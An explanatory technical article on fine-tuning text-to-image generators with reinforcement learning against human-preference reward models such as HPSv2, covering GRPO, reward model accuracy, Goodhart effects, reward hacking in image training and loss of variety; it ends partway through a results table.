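# Human-preference reward models as critics for image generation, and what happens when the critic is trained along with the generator

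## How an image generator is trained against a learned judge

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture to match a written prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images to produce the base model. Many then add a second stage, in which a separate model scores the generator's pictures and the training procedure adjusts the generator's weights to raise those scores. The scoring model is usually a preference reward model, a network trained on human choices between pictures made for the same prompt to predict those choices. HPSv2 is a widely used example. "Critic" is a broader term for any learned model whose scores steer the generator's training.

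The first stage, base training, approximately maximises the likelihood of the training images. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that most users care about something else, such as how good a picture looks, and that maximising likelihood more strictly often makes the pictures worse. The second stage exists to correct this mismatch.

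### From noise to a picture

Most of these generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. To train a diffusion model, a program mixes random noise into clean pictures, in amounts ranging from a trace to complete static, and the network learns to predict a slightly cleaner version of each noisy picture. To make a new picture, the sampler (the procedure that runs the network) starts from pure static and applies the network repeatedly. At each step, most samplers draw the next picture at random from a Gaussian distribution of known width, centred on the network's prediction.

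Flow models, which now dominate, use a simpler recipe. Training blends a picture with noise along a straight line:

blend = (1 − t) · picture + t · noise, with t between 0 and 1

The network takes the blend as input and learns to predict its velocity, which is noise minus picture. To generate a picture, the sampler starts with pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps against the predicted velocity until t reaches 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a common test model in this literature, takes 40 steps by default. The steps are not random, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same picture.

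### The steps as decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, to collect as much reward as possible. Black and colleagues treated denoising as a problem of this kind, with the generator as the policy. The state is the prompt, the number of steps left and the current noisy picture. The action is the next, slightly cleaner picture. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is the finished picture's score.

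Reinforcement learning requires the probability of each choice the policy makes. Nobody can feasibly compute the exact probability that a diffusion model produces a given finished picture, but treating each denoising step as a choice makes the calculation easy, because each step is a draw from a known Gaussian. An older approach, reward-weighted regression, ignores the steps and retrains the generator on its own pictures, giving more weight to those with high scores. Black and colleagues compared the two methods on image file size (both minimised and maximised) and on predicted aesthetic quality. The stepwise method reached higher rewards on every task for the same number of scored pictures.

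Flow models needed one more change, since a deterministic sampler has no random choices for a policy to learn from. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add fresh noise at every step and correct the predicted velocity to compensate, so that the pictures at each noise level follow the same distribution as before. They also found that they could train on rougher pictures, so their generator takes 10 steps per picture during training and goes back to 40 afterwards.

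### Two things called a critic

A reward model takes a prompt and a finished picture and returns a single score. A value function takes a partly denoised picture and predicts the score that the finished picture will get. Both are learned networks, and both are called critics in the literature, which causes a lot of confusion.

The value function comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where it supplies a baseline. A final score of 0.28 is better than expected if the value function predicted 0.25 from the half-finished picture, and worse than expected if it predicted 0.31. The difference between the actual and predicted scores is the advantage, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, trains a value network alongside the policy to estimate it. Errors in the reward model change what the generator is trained to produce, whereas errors in a value function used only as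 a baseline make the training signal noisier without changing which pictures it favours on average.

*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, a 2025 paper on flow models, credits group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) with removing the need for a critic model. "Critic" here means the value network; a reward model still scores every picture. Without a value network, every step that led to a picture receives the same credit, although the early steps settle the composition and the late ones only refine detail (Liu, He and Li, 2026, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*). Some newer methods therefore bring back a learned value function.

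### Two routes from a score to a weight update

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups methods by how they obtain a gradient, either by differentiating through the sampler or by approximating a policy gradient.

Differentiating through the sampler works because the reward model is a neural network. The gradient of its score shows how to change each pixel to raise it, and applying the chain rule back through the denoising steps shows how to change the generator's weights. ReFL and DRaFT are the best-known methods of this type. They get a lot of information from each image, but they need a reward with a usable derivative.

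Reinforcement learning needs only the score. The sampler makes some pictures, the critic scores them, and the update raises the probability of the steps that led to high scores. In the basic version of Black and colleagues, with x₀ for the finished picture, xₜ for the picture with t steps left, c for the prompt and r for the reward, the update follows the average of

Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c)

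Each term is the change in the weights that would make one step more likely, multiplied by the final score. The reward can come from anything that returns a number. Black and colleagues used the size of the JPEG file, and training to minimise it produced pictures with smooth surfaces and no background. Liu and colleagues used an object detector to count objects, so a picture of three dogs scores 0.75 if the prompt specified four.

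It is not yet clear which route is safer. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports a hypothesis from earlier work that the gradient route exploits a critic's flaws more readily because it has direct access to the critic's gradients. This is plausible, since a gradient points toward whatever raises the score, including changes that exploit the critic's flaws. The paper's own experiments concern reinforcement learning, so they do not settle the question.

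### Group relative policy optimisation

GRPO is now the usual form of the reinforcement-learning route. For each prompt the generator makes a group of pictures from different random noise, and the reward model scores them all. The group's own average then does the job of the value function:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes the steps that led to above-average pictures more likely and those that led to below-average pictures less likely. Because the algorithm uses each batch of pictures for several updates, it multiplies each term by the ratio of the step's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that made the picture. It clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1 so that no single batch changes the generator much. The objective often also includes a KL penalty, which increases as the generator moves away from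 the base model.

Suppose a reward model scores four pictures generated from the same prompt at 0.27, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.29. The mean is 0.28, and the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean) is about 0.0071.

| Picture | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | −0.01 | −1.4 |
| B | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.29 | +0.01 | +1.4 |

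Scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 would give the same advantages. The division removes the size of the gaps, so a group of pictures with nearly equal scores pushes the generator as hard as a group with one very high score and one very low one.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage". They show that the update is divided by the group's standard deviation, and they observe that HPSv2 and similar models often give very similar scores to pictures for the same prompt. Hong and colleagues report an example in which HPS, the family to which HPSv2 belongs, gave 0.2878 to a picture that human annotators had marked as free of visual faults and 0.2893 to a faulty one for the same prompt. If these two pictures formed a group, the clean one would get an advantage of −1 and the faulty one +1.

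The division keeps prompts with widely spread scores from dominating the others, and if picture D really is slightly better than picture A, a strong push towards D is useful. If the gap comes from the reward model's error, the harm depends on the kind of error. Random errors differ in direction from group to group and largely cancel over thousands of prompts, but updates repeatedly amplify a steady bias, such as one towards saturated colour, because it always points the same way.

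### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Training maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what people want. Some surveys obscure this. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), for instance, classes the whole approach as learning from "verifiable" rewards, a category in which it includes automated evaluators. The label suits an object counter, but a model of human taste can be verified only against more human judgements. Hong and colleagues accordingly describe most rewards for image generation as non-verifiable and imperfect.

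Over-optimisation is training past the point where a rising proxy reward still means better pictures. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in language models. Human labels cost too much for the purpose, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human public and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained other reward models on its judgements and optimised language models against those. The gold reward climbed at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. (Usage varies. Black and colleagues mean by over-optimisation that a generator has moved too far from its original distribution to be useful, a matter of distance rather than of a gap between two scores.)

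Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward by exploiting the critic's errors. It is one way to reach over-optimisation, which is a stretch of the training curve. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) was the first formal treatment of the idea. It calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way. Its example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but whose proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, but only because the robot has few options. The paper proves that once policies may act at random in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it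 or the true reward is constant.

By that standard, every useful critic of images is hackable, so the definition cannot separate good critics from bad ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. For an image generator, the natural reference is the base model, so the test is whether people like the tuned model's images less than the base model's.

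### Two forms of Goodhart's law

The general principle here is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law, two of which apply directly to image critics.

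One is selection on a noisy measure, which they call regressional. Let the critic's score equal true quality plus independent noise. Whoever picks the highest scores picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both follow normal distributions, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality and noise have equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. In a group of near-identical pictures, quality hardly varies, so the real share may be close to nothing, but GRPO still scales the score differences up to full size. With such well-behaved noise, true quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly, and Gao and colleagues conclude that this noise cannot by itself explain the fall they measured. Heavy-tailed noise can do more harm. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an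 application to value alignment* (2024), if extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, a higher score can go with lower quality among the very top scores.

In the other mechanism, the extremal one, optimisation pushes into regions where nobody fitted the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a gauge that reads wind speed correctly up to its design limit and too low beyond it. A curve fitted to a narrow range of data fails in the same way beyond that range. A preference reward model learns from pictures people have already judged, and a generator under training soon makes pictures unlike any of those. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern in which high scores go with real quality early in training, but superficial features dominate the score once optimisation reaches outputs that were rare in the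 evaluator's training data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two mechanisms to interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

Averaging several critics, or collecting more human choices on the same kind of picture, reduces noise in the critic's scores. Neither helps much with kinds of pictures that no annotator has judged. The remedy there is either to keep the generator from producing such pictures or to collect human judgements on them.

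### What stays frozen and what moves

The reward model usually stays frozen while the generator trains, so all the human judgement in the system predates the run. Training updates the generator's weights using a gradient or an advantage computed from the reward model's scores. If the run includes a value function, training also updates it to reduce the gap between its predictions and the scores that finished images receive. The value function has to adapt as the generator changes, but the way the reward model scores images stays the same.

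Joint training updates the reward model during the same run as the generator, so the reward model needs its own training signal. New human choices could provide it, but collecting them costs money. Using a set of reference images as positive examples is cheaper, but these show only what somebody considered good, not how people would choose between two of the generator's latest attempts. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. Updating the critic may stop it from going out of date as the generator changes, but depending on the training signal, the critic may also stop predicting the human preferences it was meant to predict.

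## Why models trained on human choices became the usual critics

A critic that steers a generator's training has to score one picture against one prompt in a way that tracks what people like. Before 2023, researchers compared image generators mostly with two automatic measures, FID and CLIP similarity. FID cannot score a single picture, and CLIP similarity measures how well a picture matches the text, which is only part of what people care about.

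### What the earlier measures missed

To compute the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a program passes a set of real photographs and a set of generated pictures through an image-recognition network called Inception. It summarises each set by the mean and covariance of the network's internal features, then measures the distance between the two summaries. A lower distance means the generated set looks more like the photographs. The calculation needs many pictures and does not use the prompts.

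FID can also contradict human judgement. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain et al., 2023) compared the two using 100 captions from MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs. Three models, at three settings each, generated pictures for every caption, and human experts (friends and colleagues of the researchers) ranked the nine results. Win rates from these rankings had a correlation of −0.900 with win rates from FID. The researchers suspect that the disagreement comes from the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the generator follows the prompt. High settings give vivid pictures, which people usually prefer but which look less like the snapshots in MS-COCO.

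*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ranked six generators by human preference and found a correlation of only 0.09 between that ranking and the ranking by FID. The paper measured FID on MS-COCO captions and human preference on prompts from real users, so the difference in prompts may explain some of the mismatch.

CLIP similarity does give a score to each picture. CLIP is a pair of networks trained on captioned images from the internet. One turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and the other turns a picture into a vector, and training makes the two vectors point in similar directions when the caption belongs to the picture. However, a dull picture of a cat can match "a cat" as well as a beautiful one does. In the six-generator comparison, CLIP similarity put Stable Diffusion 1.4 first, while people put it fourth. On individual choices from Pick-a-Pic, CLIP predicted what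 users chose 60.8% of the time, against 56.8% for random guessing. (Guessing beats 50% there because the scoring rule gives half a point for some ties.)

### How HPSv2 learns from choices

HPSv2 is CLIP fine-tuned on human choices. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected 798,090 of them in *Human Preference Score v2*. The abstract gives 433,760 as the number of image pairs, but the datasheet gives it as the number of images. The training set has 107,515 groups of four images, and the test set has 400 groups of nine or ten.

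One annotator ranked each training group of four pictures from best to worst. Each ranking contains six pairwise choices, so the 645,090 training choices come from about a sixth as many separate judgements. Ten annotators ranked each test group, producing the other 153,000 choices.

The prompts came from COCO captions and from DiffusionDB, a public database of prompts that users had written for image generators. About 15% of the DiffusionDB prompts name a single illustrator, Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain the word "artstation", an art-sharing site. Such terms work only on generators whose training data included them, and users often combined contradictory ones. The researchers had ChatGPT remove these terms and rewrite each prompt as a plain sentence. For example, a request for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting that was also hyperrealist became a request for a regal depiction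 of her. Annotators could understand the cleaned prompts more easily, but their choices provide less information about whether a picture follows a requested style.

The training pictures came from four generators (CogView2, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0) and from COCO photographs. Fifty labellers with no special training in art ranked them, and seven checkers reviewed at least a tenth of the work. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and 61% were hired.

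Under the written guidance, a clean picture should rank above a blurred or malformed one even if the malformed one matches the prompt better. The match to the prompt decides between pictures that look about equally good. For example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the guidance ranks a picture of a cat with elf ears instead of horns above one with severe structural faults and blur.

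To score a picture, the network shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels, turns it into a vector of 1,024 numbers and compares this with the prompt's vector:

s = (text vector · image vector) / τ

The dot multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. τ is a temperature, a number that the network learns and that sets how much a small difference in similarity matters. The model then converts the scores of two pictures into the probability that a person picks the first:

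p = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. The loss is −log p for the picture that the annotator chose. The paper writes it as a KL divergence between the human choice and the prediction, which is equivalent when the choice is definite. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap between the two scores is proportional to 1 − p, so a pair that the model gets badly wrong changes the weights much more than one it already predicts with 95% confidence.

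Training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 pairs, which is less than one pass through the data. The researchers updated the last 20 of the image encoder's 32 layers and the last 11 of the text encoder's 24. Freezing the image encoder completely lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 78.4%, while freezing the text encoder lowered it only to 82.9%. Training on human choices therefore improved CLIP mostly by changing how it encodes images, and its encoding of prompts hardly had to change.

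### From two scores to a probability

When HPSv2 evaluates pictures, its formula multiplies the similarity by 100. Suppose two pictures for the same prompt have similarities of 0.29 and 0.27. The scaled scores are 29 and 27, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88

A gap of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.73. These figures assume the learned temperature corresponds to the same scale of 100. A different temperature would change the probabilities but not the ranking of the pictures.

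In the example from Hong and colleagues, an HPS model scored a faulty picture 0.0015 above a clean one. On the same scale, that gap means the faulty picture has only a 54% chance of being preferred, yet GRPO would train the generator towards it at full strength.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every picture for one prompt would not change the loss, so training does not make scores comparable across prompts. The project's code repository, *HPS v2* (2023), warns users to compare only pictures made for the same prompt, which is the only kind of comparison GRPO makes.

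### How accurate it is

HPSv2 matched the human choice on 83.3% of test pairs. Two annotators agreed with each other on 78.1%, and one annotator agreed with the group's averaged ranking on 85.0%. The published test file stores the averaged ranking, so 85.0% seems to be the right comparison. If so, HPSv2 is slightly less accurate than a typical annotator at predicting the average opinion. The researchers also chose the training settings by their accuracy on this same test set, which slightly inflates the result.

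Annotator agreement and HPSv2's accuracy both vary widely around the average, depending on which generators are compared. Between GLIDE, a weak early generator, and Stable Diffusion 2.0, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time and HPSv2 was right on 98.8% of pairs. Between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, the figures were 65.2% and 72.0%. Comparisons in reinforcement learning are closer still, because the pictures all come from one generator, whereas every pair in HPSv2's training data comes from two different sources. The test set of Xu and colleagues, whose pictures all come from Stable Diffusion, is probably a better guide to accuracy during training. HPSv2 scored 65.7% on it, and two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time.

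HPSv2's accuracy was higher than the annotators' agreement with one another on every pair of sources that did not include the generator VQGAN+CLIP, but lower on six of the nine pairs that did. When VQGAN+CLIP was compared with Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, annotators agreed 81.9% of the time, but HPSv2 was right only 70.5% of the time. VQGAN+CLIP adjusts a picture until its CLIP similarity to the prompt is high, so a critic built from CLIP may well overrate the result. This explanation is tentative, because FuseDream works in a similar way and HPSv2 judged its pictures accurately in every comparison that did not involve VQGAN+CLIP.

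HPSv2.1 followed in early 2024. The repository describes its training data only as "higher quality datasets", so they cannot be inspected in the same way. Accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.1% on the original test set and from 73.2% to 74.8% on a newer one with pictures from ten better generators. The scores also became much more spread out. On the project's benchmark, the average gap between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer SDXL Refiner grew from 0.85 points to 5.99. Converted to probabilities on the scale of 100, these gaps become 0.70 and 0.998. The small gain in accuracy does not justify that much extra confidence, so it is safer to use either version's scores only to rank images.

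### ImageReward and PickScore

Two other preference reward models appeared in the same year. One of them, ImageReward, also took its prompts from DiffusionDB, but kept the users' wording and selected 10,000 prompts for variety. Annotators from a professional labelling company rated each picture on its match to the prompt, its fidelity (whether bodies and objects have the right form) and its harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine pictures for each prompt. This took two months and produced 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts. For most tasks, the instructions put fidelity and harmlessness above the match to the prompt, much like HPSv2's guidance.

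Xu and colleagues built the model on BLIP, which reads the prompt and the picture together, whereas CLIP encodes them separately. Trained on the same comparisons, BLIP reached 65.1% accuracy and CLIP 63.0%. The loss is again Bradley–Terry. The model overfitted quickly, memorising its training comparisons, and worked best with 70% of its layers frozen.

PickScore was trained on choices by people who wanted the pictures for themselves. Kirstain and colleagues built a web application that shows users two pictures for their own prompt. The user picks one or declares a tie, and the application replaces the losing picture with a new one. The training data contain 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 users. The model starts from the same size of CLIP as HPSv2 and uses the same loss, except that a tie has a target of one half for each picture. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

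PickScore correctly predicted Pick-a-Pic users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts. The Pick-a-Pic paper calls this superhuman but adds that the experts did not know what the user had in mind. The result shows how hard it is to guess a stranger's choice from the prompt alone.

| | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | 50 contract labellers | Annotators from a labelling company | 4,375 users of a web application |
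| Prompts | DiffusionDB (rewritten) and COCO captions | DiffusionDB | The users' own |
| Comparisons | 645,090 for training | 136,892 in total | 583,747 for training |
| Starting network | CLIP | BLIP | CLIP |
| Accuracy on HPSv2's test set | 83.3% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Accuracy on ImageReward's test set | 65.7% | 65.1% | 62.9% |
| Accuracy on PickScore's test set | – | 61.1% | 70.5% |

HPSv2 and PickScore each lead on their own test set by a clear margin, and ImageReward loses narrowly to HPSv2 on its own. The three groups of people judged different pictures under different instructions, so "human preference" means something slightly different in each column. (PickScore's test predates HPSv2. The first version of HPS, which learned from about 25,000 choices by Discord users, scored 66.7% on it.)

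### The case for using them

A reinforcement-learning run needs a score for every picture the generator makes, and nobody can label these pictures beforehand because they don't exist yet. HPSv2 is still used for this scoring in 2026. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) describes a GRPO run with 32 prompts per batch, 16 pictures per prompt and 600 steps. If each step uses one batch, the run needs scores for about 307,000 pictures. HPSv2's training set has about 430,000 pictures, and 57 contractors took some eleven weeks to collect the data. A network that reads small pictures can score them fast enough for such a run, which people could not do.

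That run averages HPSv2's score with those from a second reward model, UnifiedReward, and a text-recognition program that checks the lettering in a picture. The scores are simple to combine because each is a single number.

A preference reward model is also differentiable, so its gradient can be used to train the generator. Xu and colleagues did this with ImageReward in their method ReFL, which runs most of the denoising steps normally and then passes the score's gradient back through a single late step. Earlier steps are of little use because ImageReward's scores do not separate good pictures from bad ones until about step 30 of 40. People preferred pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 tuned with ReFL to those from the original model in 58.8% of comparisons on real users' prompts.

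The best evidence that these scores reflect human preference comes from using them to select pictures, without training the generator. Xu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 pictures for a prompt, then had people compare the chosen pictures with ordinary output from Stable Diffusion 1.4. ImageReward's picks won 73.3% of the comparisons, PickScore's 72.2% and those of the first HPS 67.2%. The comparison with Stable Diffusion 1.4 implies that all 64 candidates came from that generator. If so, the critics must have learned more than which generators are good. Tuning with ReFL against the same three reward models gave smaller gains, with win rates between 52.9% and 58.4%.

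These models also rank whole generators better than the measures they replaced. Kirstain and colleagues used 14,000 user choices to compute Elo ratings, as used in chess, for 45 combinations of model and guidance scale. PickScore's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the users', the first HPS 0.67, ImageReward 0.49 and CLIP 0.31. PickScore has an advantage because it learned from choices made in the same application, but even ImageReward, which did not, is well ahead of CLIP.

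Scoring an image takes a little compute. Most generators denoise a compressed version of the picture, so a decoder must turn it into pixels before a conventional critic can score it. *DiT-Reward* (2026) avoids this step by building the critic from the generator itself.

### What the training data cannot teach

Each of these models was trained on pictures from the generators of its time, and *HPSv3++* (2026) attributes the same limit to later critics. HPSv2's accuracy fell from 83.3% on its original test set to 73.2% on pictures from ten better generators. Most of this drop probably came from comparing pictures that were closer in quality, since agreement between annotators also fell, from 78.1% to 65.4%. HPSv2 still did better than a single annotator on those pictures. But *HPSv3* (2025) reports that HPSv2 gave identical scores to three later generators, Playground v2.5, Infinity and Flux-dev.

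HPSv2 may also miss small details. It shrinks a 960 by 960 pixel image so that each remaining pixel represents about 18 in the original, and a malformed finger or a misspelt word may disappear. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how resolution affects people's preferences.

Wu and colleagues do not report how long annotators spent on each ranking, but their totals come to about 27 training rankings per labeller per day, which does not suggest that they rushed. A better-documented limit is that the rankings do not include reasons. If a picture loses because of a sixth finger, the data show only that it lost, and the network has to infer the cause from thousands of other pairs in which colour, composition and subject also differ.

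For the same reason, a single score combines appeal, fidelity and match to the prompt in whatever proportions the annotators used. The Aesthetic Score Predictor, a model that rates a picture's looks without seeing the prompt, predicted 76.8% of the choices in HPSv2's test set, more than ImageReward did. A critic can therefore do well on this kind of data while making little use of the prompt. On the newer test set, the same predictor scored only 57.8%, so HPSv2's 73.2% there must reflect more than a general sense of what looks good, but it is unclear from these figures whether the difference comes from finer taste or from use of the prompt.

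*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether reward models attend to the prompt, by keeping the picture fixed and checking whether each model scored a correct description higher than an incorrect one. A model that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

| Test | CLIP | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
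| Caption with an object or attribute added | 89.9% | 91.9% | 81.6% | 96.1% |
| Same things, different arrangement (Winoground) | 55.4% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.8% |
| Position of objects (WhatsUp) | 48.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 52.0% |
| Counting (CVBench) | 57.8% | 56.2% | 52.8% | 55.6% |

All three reward models can detect when a description mentions something that is not in the picture, but none can reliably distinguish a cup above a plate from a cup below it. The test compares scores across prompts, which the training loss leaves undefined, but this cannot explain the failures because the models do well on the first row under the same procedure. The original CLIP does no better, so preference training did not cause the weakness, but it did not fix it either. Su and colleagues argue that it could hardly have done so, because the two pictures in a pair usually differ in style and faults as well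 as in content, and a model can predict the winner from the style.

The single score also combines different people's preferences. HPSv2's training file does not record which annotator made which choice, so a picture that everyone mildly likes can get the same score as one that divides opinion. Pick-a-Pic keeps anonymous user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the histories of its 631 most active users to predict individual tastes. HPSv2 had 57 annotators, 37 of them aged 25 to 35, and the researchers note that their prompts neglect fields such as logos and graphic design.

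Besides serving as a training reward, HPSv2 is still used in 2026 as a baseline for new critics. Su and colleagues compare their reward model with HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the newer HPSv3.

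## What goes wrong when a generator is pushed against a fixed critic

Preference reward models work well for choosing among existing pictures. Training a generator against one is a harder test, because the generator changes in response to the scores while the critic stays fixed. Hong and colleagues ran several such training runs and recorded what happened to the pictures.

### Four rewards for one generator

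They tuned Janus-Pro, a model that can both interpret and generate pictures, in two sizes (1 billion and 7 billion parameters). They compared four rewards:

- HPS, the preference reward model
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things the prompt names
- ORM, a multimodal language model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

The researchers trained the generator for about 3,000 steps and rated its images with eight automatic scores during training. For the HPS reward, they plot only the first 1,200 steps because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards. If the HPS score also fell, the likely cause is unstable training, since a generator that exploits a critic keeps that critic's score high.

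The run is therefore more informative before the collapse. HPS and Aesthetic Score rose, but the generator got worse at including the right objects and matching the prompt. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the score being trained on but lowered HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA (a model of picture quality). The combined reward gave smaller, steadier gains.

PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. If training on HPS had made the pictures more likeable in general, PickScore should have risen too, because it also predicts human choices.

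Hong and colleagues call this mismatch between scores a direct manifestation of reward hacking. This slightly overstates the case, since a generator that makes more attractive but somewhat less accurate pictures would show the same mismatch, and some users might accept that trade-off. The pictures are stronger evidence. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and colours so saturated that scenes stopped looking real, and adding the detector did not fix this. Training on the detector or ORM produced plainer, less varied scenes built around the named objects. All four rewards led to structural faults, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

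### A test on faulty pictures

To check whether reward models penalise such faults, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair were for the same prompt, and human annotators had judged one free of visual faults and the other faulty. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Scoring model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
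| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

On 202 pairs without ties, random guessing would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. HPS and DeQA fall inside that range, so the test doesn't show that they can detect these faults. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, another model of picture quality, fall below it, meaning they tended to score the faulty picture higher, so a generator trained to raise either score could learn to produce faults.

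The detector and ORM fail differently, usually by giving both pictures the same score. When the scores differed, the clean picture scored higher in 46 of 59 pairs for the detector and 39 of 53 for ORM. In GRPO, two pictures with equal scores get equal advantages, so a tie does not push the generator towards or away from the faulty picture.

An accuracy of 53% has a similar effect. If HPS's errors on faulty pictures are random, they largely cancel, and training on the reward puts almost no pressure on the generator for or against deformed hands. The training curves are consistent with this, since none of the four rewards meaningfully raised the score from ArtifactReward, a fault detector that Hong and colleagues built. This shows that the rewards failed to remove faults, but it is weaker evidence that they caused them.

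### Better or worse than the base model?

A tuned generator with garish colours might still be better than it was before tuning. Hong and colleagues tested this with WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a general-purpose multimodal model, rates images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. These ratings have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the total score.

HPS training raised the 1-billion-parameter model's total from 0.278 to 0.359, with gains on all three ratings, but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's total from 0.469 to 0.451. The larger model's aesthetic rating rose from 0.553 to 0.653, while its realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 and its consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. On a second benchmark, with two fine-tuned language models as judges, HPS training also improved the smaller model's results and worsened the larger one's. On a third, which measures how faithfully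 pictures depict real things, it slightly lowered both models' scores.

One explanation is that a critic can improve a generator whose pictures are worse than those the critic was trained on, but can do little for a better one. HPSv2 was trained on pictures from older generators, so the larger Janus-Pro may already have been beyond the range where HPSv2's scores are reliable. This is a guess, because the evidence comes from only two sizes of one model. Combining HPS with the detector raised the larger model's total to 0.516, well above the result for either reward alone, so the HPS score was still useful when the detector reward kept the objects correct.

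No person rated the tuned models in this study. GPT-4o's ratings are more independent of HPS than another CLIP-based score would be, but GPT-4o is an automatic judge with its own biases.

### Loss of variety

Generators can also lose variety, which scores for single pictures don't measure. Chen, Hu and colleagues found that generators tuned on HPSv2.1 converge on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures, with similar faces, one dominant style and frequent overexposure. They call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which they presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026.

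To measure it they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts divided equally among four kinds of variety:

- **Faces.** The prompts ask for portraits of people of different ages, ethnicities and features. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the measure is the average similarity between pairs, so lower is better.
- **Style.** The prompts name 27 styles of painting. For each generated picture, a program finds the most similar painting in a large collection. The measure reflects how many different paintings turn up, relative to the number that real paintings would find.
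- **Layout.** The generator makes several pictures of, say, three boats, and an object detector marks where the boats are. The less the positions overlap from picture to picture, the higher the measure.
- **Tone.** The prompts ask for different levels of brightness, contrast and saturation. The measure adds up how widely each of these varies across the pictures.

Chen and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.1-dev for 300 steps with each of two versions of GRPO, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, using HPSv2.1 as the reward.

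| Generator | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
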